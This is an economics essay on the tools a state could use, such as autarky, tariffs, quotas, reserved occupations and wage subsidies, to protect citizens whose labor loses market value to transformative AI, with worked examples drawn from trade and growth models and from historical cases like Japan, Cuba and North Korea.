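# Sovereign Tools for Protecting Populations Whose Labor Has Lost Its Market Value

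## What does a state lose when its citizens' work has little market value?

Most people in modern economies live on their own or a relative's wages, and governments have built social protection around that fact. They tax wages, tie pensions and unemployment insurance to past employment, and respond to hardship first by trying to get people into jobs. Transformative AI, meaning AI and robots that can do essentially all economically valuable work, would undermine this arrangement if it did the work more cheaply than people can. A government could still retrain its citizens, but employers would have little reason to offer them a wage worth taking.

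An economically redundant population consists of people whose labor, sold at market prices, no longer pays for an acceptable living. The term refers to the price of their labor, not their worth as people. They may be skilled, healthy and willing to work, and some may have jobs. Their protection depends on sovereign tools, the powers a state holds because it makes and enforces law on a territory. A state can tax, issue money, control its border, set the terms on which people use land, and own companies. It keeps these powers when wages fall, but they may be less effective, because several of them have so far depended on the citizens' work.

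### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so long as each leans toward the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. The economist David Ricardo made this principle, comparative advantage, famous in the early nineteenth century, and people often cite it in reply to fears of redundancy. It is correct and applies to people who trade with AI, but it does not guarantee anyone a living.

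Suppose that an hour of robot time yields 100 translated pages or 40 cleaned rooms, and an hour of a person's time yields one page or four rooms. The robot is better at both jobs, but it gives up two and a half pages for every room it cleans, while a person gives up only a quarter of a page, so people should clean. If robots are plentiful and rent for $2 an hour, competition pushes the price down to 2 cents for a page and 5 cents for a room. A person who switches from translating to cleaning then earns ten times as much, but that is still only 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day. If food, rent and heating cost $15 a day, he cannot live on his wages.

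Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but it doesn't keep wages above any minimum. Robots might also make food and housing cheaper, so that $2 would buy more. But both require land and energy, which data centers and robot factories would compete for.

### How far wages might fall

The cleaner in the example earns the rent on a tenth of a robot-hour, because that is what it would cost to replace him. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derived this as a general long-run result for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to turn computing power, or "compute", into any kind of useful work. If AI can do everything and compute keeps growing, total output approaches

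Y = A × (Q + the sum over all skills of CEU × H)

A worker's wage equals the output that one more unit of compute yields, multiplied by the compute needed to replicate the most computation-heavy task that people with the worker's skill can do. The wage stays above zero because that compute has other uses. But it stops rising with the economy, because growth now comes from adding to the stock of compute.

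In Restrepo's model, people would not keep any essential line of work to themselves, though a loose reading of Ricardo might suggest they would. If only humans did that work, its output would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else, and the economy would gain by automating it. People may keep work that growth does not need, such as hospitality or live performance. Pay for this work stays below the cost of the compute that could do it, because a higher wage would make automation worthwhile. The labor share, the part of national income paid for work, therefore falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would then add at most 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of the total.

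Wages could shrink to a tiny share of the economy and still provide a good income if the economy were large enough. Restrepo proves that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Some groups of workers could still lose, and suddenly, when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do. If production also needs scarce land or energy, people must compete with AI for them and the proof fails. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of both and because the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. But people who own no land would receive none of the rents, so they could still be worse off.

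Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, was more worried about scarce inputs. He argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the supply of AI workers could grow much faster than the physical resources they work with, so that each additional worker, human or artificial, would add less and less. He put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal estimates, but formal work supports the mechanism. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) considers an economy where machines substitute perfectly for labor and both need natural resources. In the long run, the return on capital determines the wage, and resource owners receive all the gains from productivity growth. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive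 an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse once automation is complete, and can collapse earlier if automation outruns the building of new capital.

Restrepo's cap and Barnett's forecast can both be true, because a wage can be positive, equal to the cost of replacing the worker, and still too low to live on. Most of the disagreement is about how scarce land and energy will be.

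Other economists expect human work to keep its value, as it has through past automation. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why machines have so far raised wages: a hammer is worth little without a hand to use it, so more hammers make hands more valuable. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when robots can supply the hands. In Fortune's (2026) account, the economist Alex Imas draws a different lesson from the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers around 1900 and employs under 2% today. Food became cheap, and people spent their money and working hours on other things. Imas's *What will be scarce?* predicts a similar move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for having a human do the work.

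In an interview with Imas, Patel wondered whether people serving other people could ever make up a big part of an economy in which machines can do everything physical. Restrepo would answer that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. That is persuasive for medicine but much less so for a wedding singer or a priest. If some customers specifically want a human, no amount of compute can replicate the service, and Restrepo's cap does not apply to it. The wage then depends on how much the owners of AI choose to spend on human company, and on how many people. Imas may well be right that such jobs will exist, but a further argument is needed to show that they would support most of a population, especially in a country whose residents own little AI.

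### The labor market in late 2026

Mass redundancy is hypothetical. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that unemployment fell only because people left the workforce. Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year, while inflation was 3.7%. Rainey quotes two economists who interpreted the figures differently, though neither described an economy that has no use for human labor. One saw a sign of full employment, with too few idle people left to hire. The other called the figures shockingly weak and described a market with little hiring and little firing.

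The signs of strain are mostly among office workers and people starting their careers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes research finding that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, because of hiring that never happened. The researchers name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the fields most exposed to AI. Those are serious losses for people starting out, but work was still available, and earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

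### What goes with the labor share

Labor's share of income can fall even as wages rise. The US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would lower it again while raising average wages. Workers as a group can do well for a time under those conditions, but gains and losses would be uneven. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages rise for people whose skills complement AI and fall during the transition for people it can replace. A falling labor share also affects the state directly. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's, by Dorrell's figures, and that revenue would shrink just as more people came to need support.

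Poorer countries stand to lose their main route to wealth. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes this route as a ladder. A country with cheap labor starts with simple exports such as clothing, learns from the work, and moves up to steel, electronics and services. South Korea's yearly output per person rose this way from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. At the bottom of the ladder, a garment worker earning $3 a day competes with an American earning $150, and the wage gap makes up for poor roads and inexperienced managers. If a machine does the sewing, the wage gap no longer helps. Kenya and other countries had chosen call centers and data entry as a way to skip the factory stage, but that work is even easier to automate.

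Korinek and Stiglitz show how such a country can end up poorer in absolute terms while the world grows richer. In their model the poor country exports labor-intensive goods, and the rest of the world combines them with capital K according to

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where L is all the labor in the world economy and 1 − α is labor's share of output. Automation raises α. It increases total output and cuts the share that goes to labor, and the second effect is the larger one as long as capital per worker stays below e^(1/(1−α)). Take two units of capital per worker and let labor's share drop from 60% to 50%. World output rises by about 7%, and the income of the country that lives by its labor falls by about 11%. Accumulating more capital can repair the damage over time, unless land or other natural resources are scarce enough to absorb the gain. Within one country a government could tax the winners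 and compensate the losers. Here the winners live abroad, and no institution exists that could make them pay.

Trammell extends the argument to full automation. Poor countries have been catching up for about 75 years because imported machines and methods could quickly make their plentiful, underused labor productive. Once machines can do the work without people, that source of growth disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly proportional to the capital it started with. A country that is poor when this period begins would have no obvious way to catch up.

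Citizens also lose the bargaining power that comes from withholding their work. American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a complete ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks, and won a narrower protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Dorrell presents both strikes as early popular resistance to automation. In both cases employers could not yet replace the strikers, which suggests that workers have most to gain from such deals before the technology is ready. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped today the economy would collapse, and that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". A government in that world could ignore a general strike, and it might also have less reason to provide for the strikers.

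### Home, host and importing states

How much these losses hurt a state depends on its position in the AI economy. A home state, such as the United States or China today, is one where leading AI companies are headquartered and subject to its law. It may have as many redundant workers as other states, but the income that replaces its workers' wages arises within its jurisdiction.

A host state has no leading AI company but holds something that such companies need, such as data centers, energy, chip plants or minerals. American firms are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, as Trammell notes, and the quality of the local workforce matters little. Host states can bargain over access to what they hold, but the income at stake may be modest. Natural resources of every kind earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of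 those in poor countries.

An importing state mainly buys AI services from abroad. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when a business such as a local accounting firm hands its work to a foreign AI agent. The customers are still local, but part of what they pay now leaves the country, and exports have to cover it. Suppose residents spend 30 cents of every dollar on tradable goods and 40 cents on local services that could use AI. If a fifth of the revenue from those services goes to foreign agents, each dollar of spending requires 38 cents of tradable output instead of 30. With tradable output unchanged, national income is 21% lower.

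In Levy Yeyati's model, this loss sets in once wages have fallen to the reservation wage, the lowest at which people will supply paid work. Until then, displaced workers move to lower-paid jobs; afterwards they work fewer hours or none. The effect on the country then depends largely on how the foreign supplier and the local buyer divide the cost saving. With Brazil's national accounts as the reference, further AI use in local services reduces the country's output, measured as value added at constant prices, if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving, however cheap the agents are to run. The threshold for tradable goods is about 66%, because exporters who adopt AI can sell more abroad, which helps pay for it. Consumption can hold up better than income if the supplier passes on enough of the saving in lower prices. Nobody has yet measured how suppliers and buyers split the saving,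 so it is unknown whether Brazil is above or below these thresholds.

### Four tests for a sovereign tool

The same tool can be strong in a home state and nearly useless in an importing one. Before a population relies on any of them, it has reason to ask:

1. What real goods does the tool secure? People need food, housing, energy and medical care. A banknote or a share in a public fund helps only if it buys them.
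2. How easily can people and companies evade it? Land stays where it is, while an AI company may be able to move its profits, or its computing, to another country.
3. Can outsiders overrule it? A state may have every legal right to tax a foreign supplier and still back down when the supplier's government threatens to retaliate.
4. Do rulers have reason to use it for the population? The revenue from a data center can pay for pensions, and it can equally well pay for a palace guard.

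## Could a population cut off from the AI economy support itself?

Even if no AI company will pay for human labor, a baker can still bake for a roofer, and the roofer can still mend the baker's roof. A population that cannot sell its labor to the AI economy could therefore, in principle, ignore that economy and live about as well as it did before AI. Economists call an economy that does not trade with the outside world an autarky. If people can always fall back on autarky, it sets a floor under their living standards at about the pre-AI level, though they might do better by dealing with the AI economy.

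### Conditions for a floor

Restrepo's proof that total wages would not fall depends on this option being possible, even if nobody takes it. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moves to a "no-AGI zone" and produces there as people did before AGI. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so a small economy produces as much per person as a large one, and the group would produce on average what such workers earned before AGI. The AGI economy would lose output worth their current wages. If the old wages were higher on average than the current ones, the move would raise total output. But in competitive markets no such move can raise total output, so current wages must be at least as high, on average, as the old ones.

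Workers in this model need only their skills, but real people would also need energy, land for food and housing, and machines, along with the knowledge to run and repair them. Horse numbers collapsed once engines could do their work. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that people might escape this fate partly because, unlike horses, they can own capital and use technology. Tabarrok is defending the value of human work inside the AI economy, but this point matters at least as much outside it. A displaced farmer with a tractor can feed many people if someone nearby can still make spare parts.

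The closed economy must also be large enough to spread fixed costs over many people. An insulin factory costs about the same to build and staff whether it serves one million people or 50 million. If it costs $100 million a year, each resident's share is $2 in a country of 50 million and $100 in a country of one million. A modern economy relies on thousands of products that, like insulin, have high fixed costs.

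An AI economy that ignores people does them less harm than one that takes their land. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on an online forum, imagines about 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade among themselves and abandon the rest of humanity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that these owners would also have to own or steal the world's natural resources, because everyone else could otherwise build AGI later. He thought this looked more like a violent takeover than a peaceful secession. His argument is reassuring for people who own their fields and power stations and have a state to defend them, but it offers little to tenants, or to a country whose best land already belongs to foreigners.

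Even a population with enough land to support itself can lose that ability through trade. As Patel points out, an economy of people serving people is not closed, because those people also want to buy automated goods. If a baker buys a robot-made coat for a tenth of the local tailor's price, the baker saves money but the tailor loses a customer. Outsiders want nothing that the baker or the tailor makes, so the town must pay for its coats from savings and then by selling houses and fields. Each sale makes sense to the seller, but together the sales use up the land the town needs to live on. To prevent this, a government has to limit what residents buy from outside or what they can sell to pay for it. Instead of banning the coats, it could tax trade, which can leave people better off than autarky, or issue a local currency that outsiders refuse, which would also restrain imports.

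### The cost of closing an economy

Trade economists have a short formula for the income a country would lose by closing its borders. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many trade models give the same answer, although they differ in how firms compete and why countries trade:

Loss = 1 − L^(1/e)

Here L is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods (it stood for labor in an earlier formula). The trade elasticity, e, measures how readily buyers switch between imports and domestic goods. If importing becomes 1% more expensive, spending on imports falls by about e% relative to spending on domestic goods.

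The formula estimates how much people gain from imports using how much they import and how easily they would switch between domestic and foreign goods. When e is high, buyers switch to imports for a slight price advantage, so even a country that imports a lot may save little on each purchase. When e is low, buyers switch only for a large saving, so heavy imports indicate that trade has made them much better off. Closing the border raises L to 1 and eliminates the whole saving.

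Arkolakis and colleagues cite estimates of the trade elasticity between 5 and 10. With an elasticity of 5, a country that spends 70% of its money on domestic goods would lose about 7% of its real income by ending all trade, and a country that spends 30% would lose about 21%. The United States, where imports made up 7% of spending in 2000, would have lost between 0.7% and 1.4%.

In these models, a country's income under autarky depends only on what it can make for itself, so a larger loss from closing does not mean a lower income afterward. If income under autarky is 100, a country with L = 0.7 earns about 107 while it trades and a country with L = 0.3 earns about 127, and both return to 100 when they close. An importing state that came to buy most of its goods and services from AI companies would therefore lose more by closing, mainly because it had gained more from trade. Its income would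 fall below 100 if its own farms and workshops had decayed in the meantime, which seems likely after a decade or two because few owners maintain a factory whose products they cannot sell.

In these models, labor is the only factor of production and everyone works, so they cannot represent a country where trade with AI companies enriches the owners of capital and leaves workers without an income. Closing the economy to trade could make those workers better off even if average income fell.

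In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because it treats imports as one bundle with a single elasticity. People can do without foreign furniture far more easily than foreign fuel. Arkolakis and colleagues note that the simple version fails when an economy has several sectors, or when it imports goods that its own producers use as inputs. If each sector takes a fixed share b of spending, the loss becomes 1 minus the product of L^(b/e) over all sectors. Suppose nine-tenths of spending goes to ordinary goods, with L = 0.75 and e = 5, and one-tenth to fuel and medicines, with L = 0.25 and e = 1. The country still spends 70% of its money on domestic goods, but closing costs it 17% of its income, compared with 7% under the simple formula.

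Losing an imported input can do more damage than its price suggests. A country may spend 1% of its income on foreign fertilizer and lose a quarter of its harvest without it. If hospitals and power grids come to depend on foreign AI, losing access to it could be just as disruptive, at least until people relearned how to run them without it.

### Japan and the United States

Japan isolated itself for more than 200 years and then, in the mid-nineteenth century, went from almost no trade to almost free trade within seven years. Western powers left it little freedom to soften the change with tariffs. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) used this episode to estimate how much more income the Japanese of 1851–53 would have needed to afford what they could have consumed with trade.

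One way to estimate what Japan gained by opening to trade is to value the goods it then traded at the prices that prevailed before. If the silk it exported would have fetched 10 at the old prices, and the cloth it imported would have cost 18, the country gained 8. This method overstates the gain if silk becomes more expensive to produce as output grows, so it yields an upper limit, which for Japan was 8 to 9% of GDP. An older estimate by J. Richard Huber, based on how far the prices of some key goods had moved, put the gain as high as 65%.

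Bernhofen and Brown (2012) later estimated that Japan would have lost 6.3 to 7.7% of its productive capacity if it had suspended trade between 1865 and 1876. They also found that trade was worth as much to Japan as having 5.5% more female workers, 3.3% more male workers and 3.9% more arable land.

The United States tried something close to autarky in December 1807, when it banned its own international shipping for about 15 months. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) uses monthly export and import prices to estimate the loss at about 5% of the country's 1807 output. Exports and shipping had earned about 13% of that output. The loss was smaller than this share because some trade continued and American producers began to make goods that the country had previously imported. The estimate depends on the method used, and Irwin's 2001 draft put the loss at about 8%.

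Losses of 5 to 9% would be tolerable for a population whose alternative was a wage it could not live on. But these estimates come from largely farming societies that could feed themselves and ran mostly on wood, water and muscle. They also hold technology fixed. Bernhofen and Brown deliberately studied the years before Japan imported the foreign production methods that later transformed its economy. If Japan had stayed closed for another century, it would surely have given up far more than 9%.

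### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba before 1990 depended much more on outsiders. The Soviet bloc supplied most of its fuel and machinery and paid well above the world price for its sugar. When that arrangement collapsed, Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters, and its output fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. Tractors and buses stood idle for lack of fuel, farmers went back to using oxen, and Cubans ate much less. If imports had made up 40% of spending, the simple formula with e = 5 would give a loss from complete closure of about 10%.

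Cuba had the same rulers and planned economy in 1993 as in 1989, so bad government alone cannot explain such a sudden fall. But the country lost a subsidy along with its trade, and the government slowed the recovery by restricting private farms and markets. Vietnam, another one-party state that had relied on Soviet aid, kept growing through the same years. It had begun to free its farmers and markets in the late 1980s, which suggests better policy could have spared Cubans some of the hardship. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Vietnam was also opening to foreign trade.

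North Korea's official doctrine was self-reliance, but its farms needed chemical fertilizer and electric pumps, which depended on cheap fuel from the Soviet Union and China. After those supplies shrank and floods struck in 1995, a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people. Meanwhile, the government maintained one of the world's largest armies and restricted private trade in food. South Korea shared the North's history until 1945 and grew rich as an exporter, but it also differs from the North in property rights and political freedom, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much harm isolation does.

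A competent government that already had its own supplies of food and energy might keep the loss close to Japan's. Without those supplies, a sudden closure could cause a loss like Cuba's in the early 1990s, even under good rulers, because farmers and factories need years to replace the fuel and machines they used to import.

### Leicht's case against self-sufficiency

A government under pressure would probably start by closing one or two sectors, not the whole economy. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that partial closure tends to spread. The essay is mainly about "middle powers", rich countries that have no leading AI company. Such a country might first favor domestic AI models in government purchasing and then put up barriers against American ones. Its companies would have to use worse or more expensive AI than their foreign rivals, and would soon need protection themselves.

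Suppose AI services make up 20% of a furniture maker's costs and the protected domestic version is twice as expensive. The firm's costs rise by 20%, so it needs a tariff of about that size to compete with imports. Hotels then pay more for furniture and lose foreign guests, so they ask for help too. Each request is reasonable given the protection already in place, but together they lead to an economy that inefficiently produces roughly the goods of 2026 while the rest of the world advances.

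Returning to the world market would be painful, especially if the outside economy had grown quickly. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries for a time and then competed successfully abroad, but Leicht points out that such countries were growing faster than the rest of the world while they were sheltered. An aging European country that closed itself off from an AI boom would be growing more slowly.

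Leicht's account of how protection spreads is convincing and gives good reason to doubt that a government could shelter one industry cheaply. It is less damaging to the idea of a floor. Leicht's complaint is about relative decline, and Leicht concedes that living standards in such a country could remain stable and even be good by today's standards, and that it would still have something to export, such as tourism or handmade goods. Someone whose wage no longer pays for food would have good reason to accept the living standard of 2026, even if people elsewhere lived far better.

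However, some of what this person would give up matters in absolute terms. Leicht imagines an eighteenth-century society that opted out of the Industrial Revolution and kept improving its sailing ships. Its people might have felt wise when they heard about Manchester's slums, but they would later have gone without penicillin. New medicine is probably the hardest thing for a closed country to forgo, because a parent whose child is dying of an illness curable abroad will not care that health care is as good as it was in 2026. The society's warships would also have been helpless against steamships, and a closed country could be similarly weak militarily.

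Leicht proposes that middle powers secure access to American AI, for instance by hosting data centers, and specialize in things the AI economy needs. Their workers would get generous but temporary unemployment insurance and retraining, as in Denmark, instead of strict job protection. This is sensible advice for a country whose displaced workers can find other jobs, but under transformative AI many could not. Access to the best models would make the country richer without giving these workers any income. Leicht acknowledges that compensating people who lose permanently is an unsolved problem.

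### Competition for land and energy

Growth elsewhere does not by itself lower the floor. A closed country that keeps its farms and power stations can produce as much food and electricity as before, however rich its neighbors become. The floor might even rise, because the country could use foreign designs for better seeds or cheaper solar panels without importing any goods. But if the country built robots that could do all its work, its people would be redundant at home, and their living standards would depend on how it shared the output.

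A fast-growing outside world makes closure harder to enforce. If incomes grow by 10% a year outside and 1% inside, a country that starts level with its neighbors will have less than a fifth of their income after 20 years. Young people would want to leave, and a customs officer could earn years of salary by letting one shipment through. Landowners would press for the right to sell to foreigners, who could offer far more than any local farmer.

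Barnett describes how AI developers can use the resources that grow food to run computers, so a large enough population of AIs could bid up the price of land until a person's wage no longer bought enough to eat. In the preindustrial economy, wages could not stay below human subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarce. AI workers remove that limit, because the lowest sustainable wage would then depend on the energy an AI needs to do the same work, which could be much less than a human body needs.

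Barnett's model treats AIs as additional workers and holds land fixed. Suppose output is proportional to workers^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1, and both workers and capital multiply by 1,000. Output rises about 500-fold. Wages fall by about half, because 1,000 times as many workers split the same share of output, while the rent on each hectare rises about 500-fold. Better technology would raise both wages and rents, and Barnett thinks it could keep wages up for many years before innovation slows.

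In this example, a family that owns its farm becomes rich, because it can lease the land to a data center and buy its food from outside. A family that rents its farm has to leave, and it can't find a no-AGI zone to move to because every other field has become just as expensive. The closed-economy floor therefore protects people only if they own enough land or their government keeps outside bidders away from it.

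Keeping the bidders away to reserve all the land for farming would also give up a lot of rent. When land earns 500 times its old rent, a government could feed the population with a small part of that money and have the rest for other uses. But people would then depend on the government to keep paying them, whereas a family with its own field could grow food even if the payments stopped.

Energy is harder to reserve if a country has to import it. A government can stop foreign data centers from buying electricity from its own dams, but it can't stop them from bidding for the oil it buys abroad. If demand from AI companies doubled the price of that oil, the country would have to export twice as much to buy the same amount, at a time when foreigners might want little of what its people make. The country could not safely cut itself off from the AI economy until it had built enough power stations,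 and it would probably have to import equipment to build them.

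## Can trade barriers keep paid work for people?

A country that depends on foreign oil or insulin cannot safely close its border to trade, but it can keep importing what its people are unable to make and restrict the goods and services that compete with their work. This should cost much less than full closure, but it might also achieve much less, because restricting foreign products does not stop local employers from replacing their staff with machines.

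### Tariffs, quotas, procurement and reserved jobs

A tariff is a tax on imports. Suppose foreign robots can make a chair for $20 and a local carpenter needs $60. A 200% tariff raises the price of the import to $60 and lets the carpenter compete. Customs officers cannot tell whether a person or a robot made a chair, so the tariff would have to cover all imported chairs, including those made by carpenters in poorer countries. Once chairs sell for $60 at home, a local investor can also buy the same robots and undercut the carpenter. Furniture making then stays in the country, but the carpenters still lose their work.

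AI services usually enter a country over the internet, without passing through customs. A government can instead tax local firms' payments to foreign AI suppliers, or it can set a quota, for instance by requiring that people handle half of all calls in a call center. South Korea has long had a quota for films, requiring cinemas to show domestic ones on a minimum number of days each year. But it is far easier for an inspector to check a cinema's program than to find out whether a person or an AI wrote an email. Firms can also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers.

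Procurement rules apply only to what the state buys, so they don't protect the jobs of people who work for private customers. A health ministry can require that people staff its hospital wards, and as the customer it can check whether they do. The extra cost appears in the ministry's budget, where voters can judge it.

A government can also reserve an occupation by making it illegal to offer the service without a person. New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, and attendants there kept filling tanks long after most other states had let drivers do it. Reserving an occupation protects its workers from domestic machines as well as foreign ones, which a tariff cannot do. It works best where the customer has to be present. If a country reserved tailoring for people but let in robot-made coats, its tailors would still lose their customers.

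### Trading freely and topping up wages

The textbook advice for a small country is to have no tariffs. Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that such a country buys too little to affect world prices, so its own residents pay the whole tariff. Suppose it imports 100 lamps at $10 each, and a 20% tariff raises the price to $12 and cuts imports to 70. The extra $2 on each of those 70 lamps goes to the treasury, so the country as a whole loses nothing on them. The other 30 lamps either go unsold or are made by local workshops for more than $10 each. If costs and preferences are evenly spread, the country loses about $30.

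This reasoning assumes that the lamp makers would otherwise have done something equally valuable. If they would have been idle, their employment may be worth more than $30. But a tariff is still a clumsy way to employ them, because it also makes lamps more expensive for every buyer. Ossa and Redding generally advise aiming a policy as closely as possible at the problem. If the problem is low wages, the state could supplement them and leave the border open to imports.

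The economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed in 1980 that a state that opens to trade can, in principle, always afford to keep the prices and wages that households face at their closed-economy levels. It does this with taxes and subsidies, while firms trade at world prices. Let c be the quantity of each good that households consumed in the closed economy, y the quantity of each good that firms produce after opening, and p the world prices. Then p·y is the value of production at world prices, and p·c is what the old consumption would cost at those prices.

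1. Households face the old prices and wages, so they work the same hours as before and buy the same goods, c.
2. Firms employ those hours to produce whatever is worth most at world prices. They could still produce c, as they did before, so p·y is at least as large as p·c.
3. Households spend their whole income, which has not changed, so the state receives everything that is left over: revenue = p·y − p·c, which cannot be negative.

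In a simple example, a closed economy has 100 workers, each of whom can make one coat or grow one sack of grain a day. They produce 50 of each, and a coat, a sack and a day's wage are each $10. Abroad, robots have cut the price of a coat to $1 and of a sack to $5. Once the border opens, firms put everyone to work growing grain, sell 50 sacks abroad for $250 and import 50 coats for $50. Households still pay $1,000 for 50 coats and 50 sacks, which are worth $300 at world prices, and the state collects the other $700 in sales taxes. Each worker now produces only $5 worth of grain a day, so the state spends $500 adding $5 to each worker's pay to restore the old wage. It can use the remaining $200 to make everyone better off than they were before trade.

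The added $5 is a wage subsidy, financed by taxing the goods that became cheaper. The subsidy can grow very large. If coats and grain both cost $1 abroad, the state would have to pay nine-tenths of every wage, and its sales taxes would exactly cover the cost. The proof also applies when the robots are in the home country, because firms there could still produce the old way.

In practice, several things could go wrong:

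- The state needs a separate tax or subsidy for every good and every kind of worker. It also has to stop smugglers, who could make $9 on each coat.
- When the state pays most of a wage, an employer can put a cousin on the payroll for almost nothing and share the subsidy with him. Inspectors would have to check that people really work.
- Firms must be competitive and earn no profits beyond a normal return, or the state must tax those profits away. If a single foreign company supplies the AI, it can set its price so high that hardly any gain is left for the country.
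- The old way of producing must remain possible. After 20 years without tailors, a country may be unable to go back to making its own coats.

If transformative AI pushes the market value of a person's work toward zero, the subsidy approaches the whole wage, and the job effectively becomes a cash grant that requires attendance. Some people might still want the job for the companionship or the routine. For the rest, the state could pay the grant directly, without needing inspectors.

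No government sets thousands of separate taxes in this way. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning asked how heavily a government should tax robots or imports if it already has an income tax. Such a tax makes production less efficient, but it narrows the gap between high and low wages, so the income tax doesn't have to redistribute as much. Using estimates of how industrial robots and Chinese imports had affected American wages, they calculated that the best tax was roughly 1 to 4% on robots and about 0.1% or less on the imports. They also showed that the best tax can shrink as automation advances, even while inequality grows.

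These figures are a strong argument against high barriers in an economy like that of the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, where most displaced workers could find other jobs. They are much weaker evidence about an economy where a large part of the population cannot earn a living, because nobody has observed how wages respond there.

### Foreign agents and idle workers

Levy Yeyati's model of imported AI agents describes an economy closer to that situation, because wages have already fallen to the reservation wage. The country produces tradable goods, local services (such as accounting) that agents can partly take over, and personal services that only people can provide.

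If agents work only in local services and trade is balanced, national income is

Income = tradable output / (share of spending on tradables + share on local services × fraction of local-service revenue paid to foreign agents)

The earlier example of a 21% loss uses this equation. With tradable output of 30, income falls from 30/0.3 = 100 without agents to 30/(0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 78.9 with them. Residents buy 23.7 of the tradables and export the remaining 6.3 to pay for the agents.

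A foreign bill of 6.3 therefore costs the country 21 in income. To free $1 of tradables for export, residents must buy $1 less of them. They spend only 30 cents of each dollar on tradables, so their income has to fall by $3.33. The loss spreads through the local economy. The accountant who has lost her job stops going to the hairdresser, who then has fewer paid hours. To keep income at 100, the country would have to raise its tradable output by 27%.

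Levy Yeyati's thresholds for the supplier's share in Brazil, about 0.15 in local services and 0.66 in tradables, depend on an agent's price relative to the cost of the people it replaces. When no agents are in use yet, an agent in local services adds to output only if its price is less than about 15% of the cost of the human work. Suppose the human work costs $10 and the supplier keeps a fifth of the saving. Even if the agent costs nothing to run, its price is $2, or 20% of the human cost, so the country loses output.

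In tradable sectors, where extra exports help pay for the agents, an agent price below about 66% of the human cost is enough. The corresponding figures for Mexico are 17% and 45%. In the model, Mexican exporters have less room to expand, so they need a larger saving, though this result depends on how much of their capital is fixed in practice.

Consumption can rise even while income falls, because the agents make local services cheaper. Suppose, in the example above, that execution by people or agents makes up half the cost of local services, and that labor makes up 60% of the cost of personal services. If agents cost half as much as the people they replace, total consumption falls by about 10%. If they cost a twentieth as much, it rises by about 8%, although income is still 21% lower. Consumption breaks even when agents cost about 13% as much as people. These are national totals, and an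 accountant who has lost her income benefits little from cheaper accounting unless the government taxes those who gain and supports her.

If the model is right, an importing state should welcome agents in its export industries and be slower to admit them to local services. Ordinary tariffs do nearly the opposite, because they protect industries that compete with foreign goods. Ossa and Redding explain that tariffs also hurt exporters. A tariff draws workers and capital out of export industries, and a country that buys less from abroad also sells less abroad. The importing state would then have less foreign currency to pay for its oil, its medicines and whatever AI it still used.

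There are two reasons for caution about restricting agents in local services. First, exporters also need accountants and lawyers, so expensive local services would make their goods less competitive, as in Leicht's account of how protection spreads. The model omits this because it assumes only households buy local services. Second, the damage comes from displaced workers staying idle. Levy Yeyati finds that with full employment, agents that save costs raise output at constant prices. If a wage subsidy could bring the displaced accountants into other useful work, the country could keep both the agents and the accountants' output.

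### When the supplier sets the price

A tariff looks more attractive when one foreign company dominates a market. Suppose an AI bookkeeper costs the company $20 a month to provide to each firm. If the service were free, 100 firms would subscribe, and each dollar added to the monthly price loses one of them. The company earns most by charging $60, at which 40 firms subscribe. A duty of $10 per subscription raises the company's best price only to $65, because it would lose too many customers by passing on the whole duty. The state collects $350 a month from the 35 remaining subscriptions, while local firms lose about $188. The country gains overall, but only five firms return to human bookkeepers.

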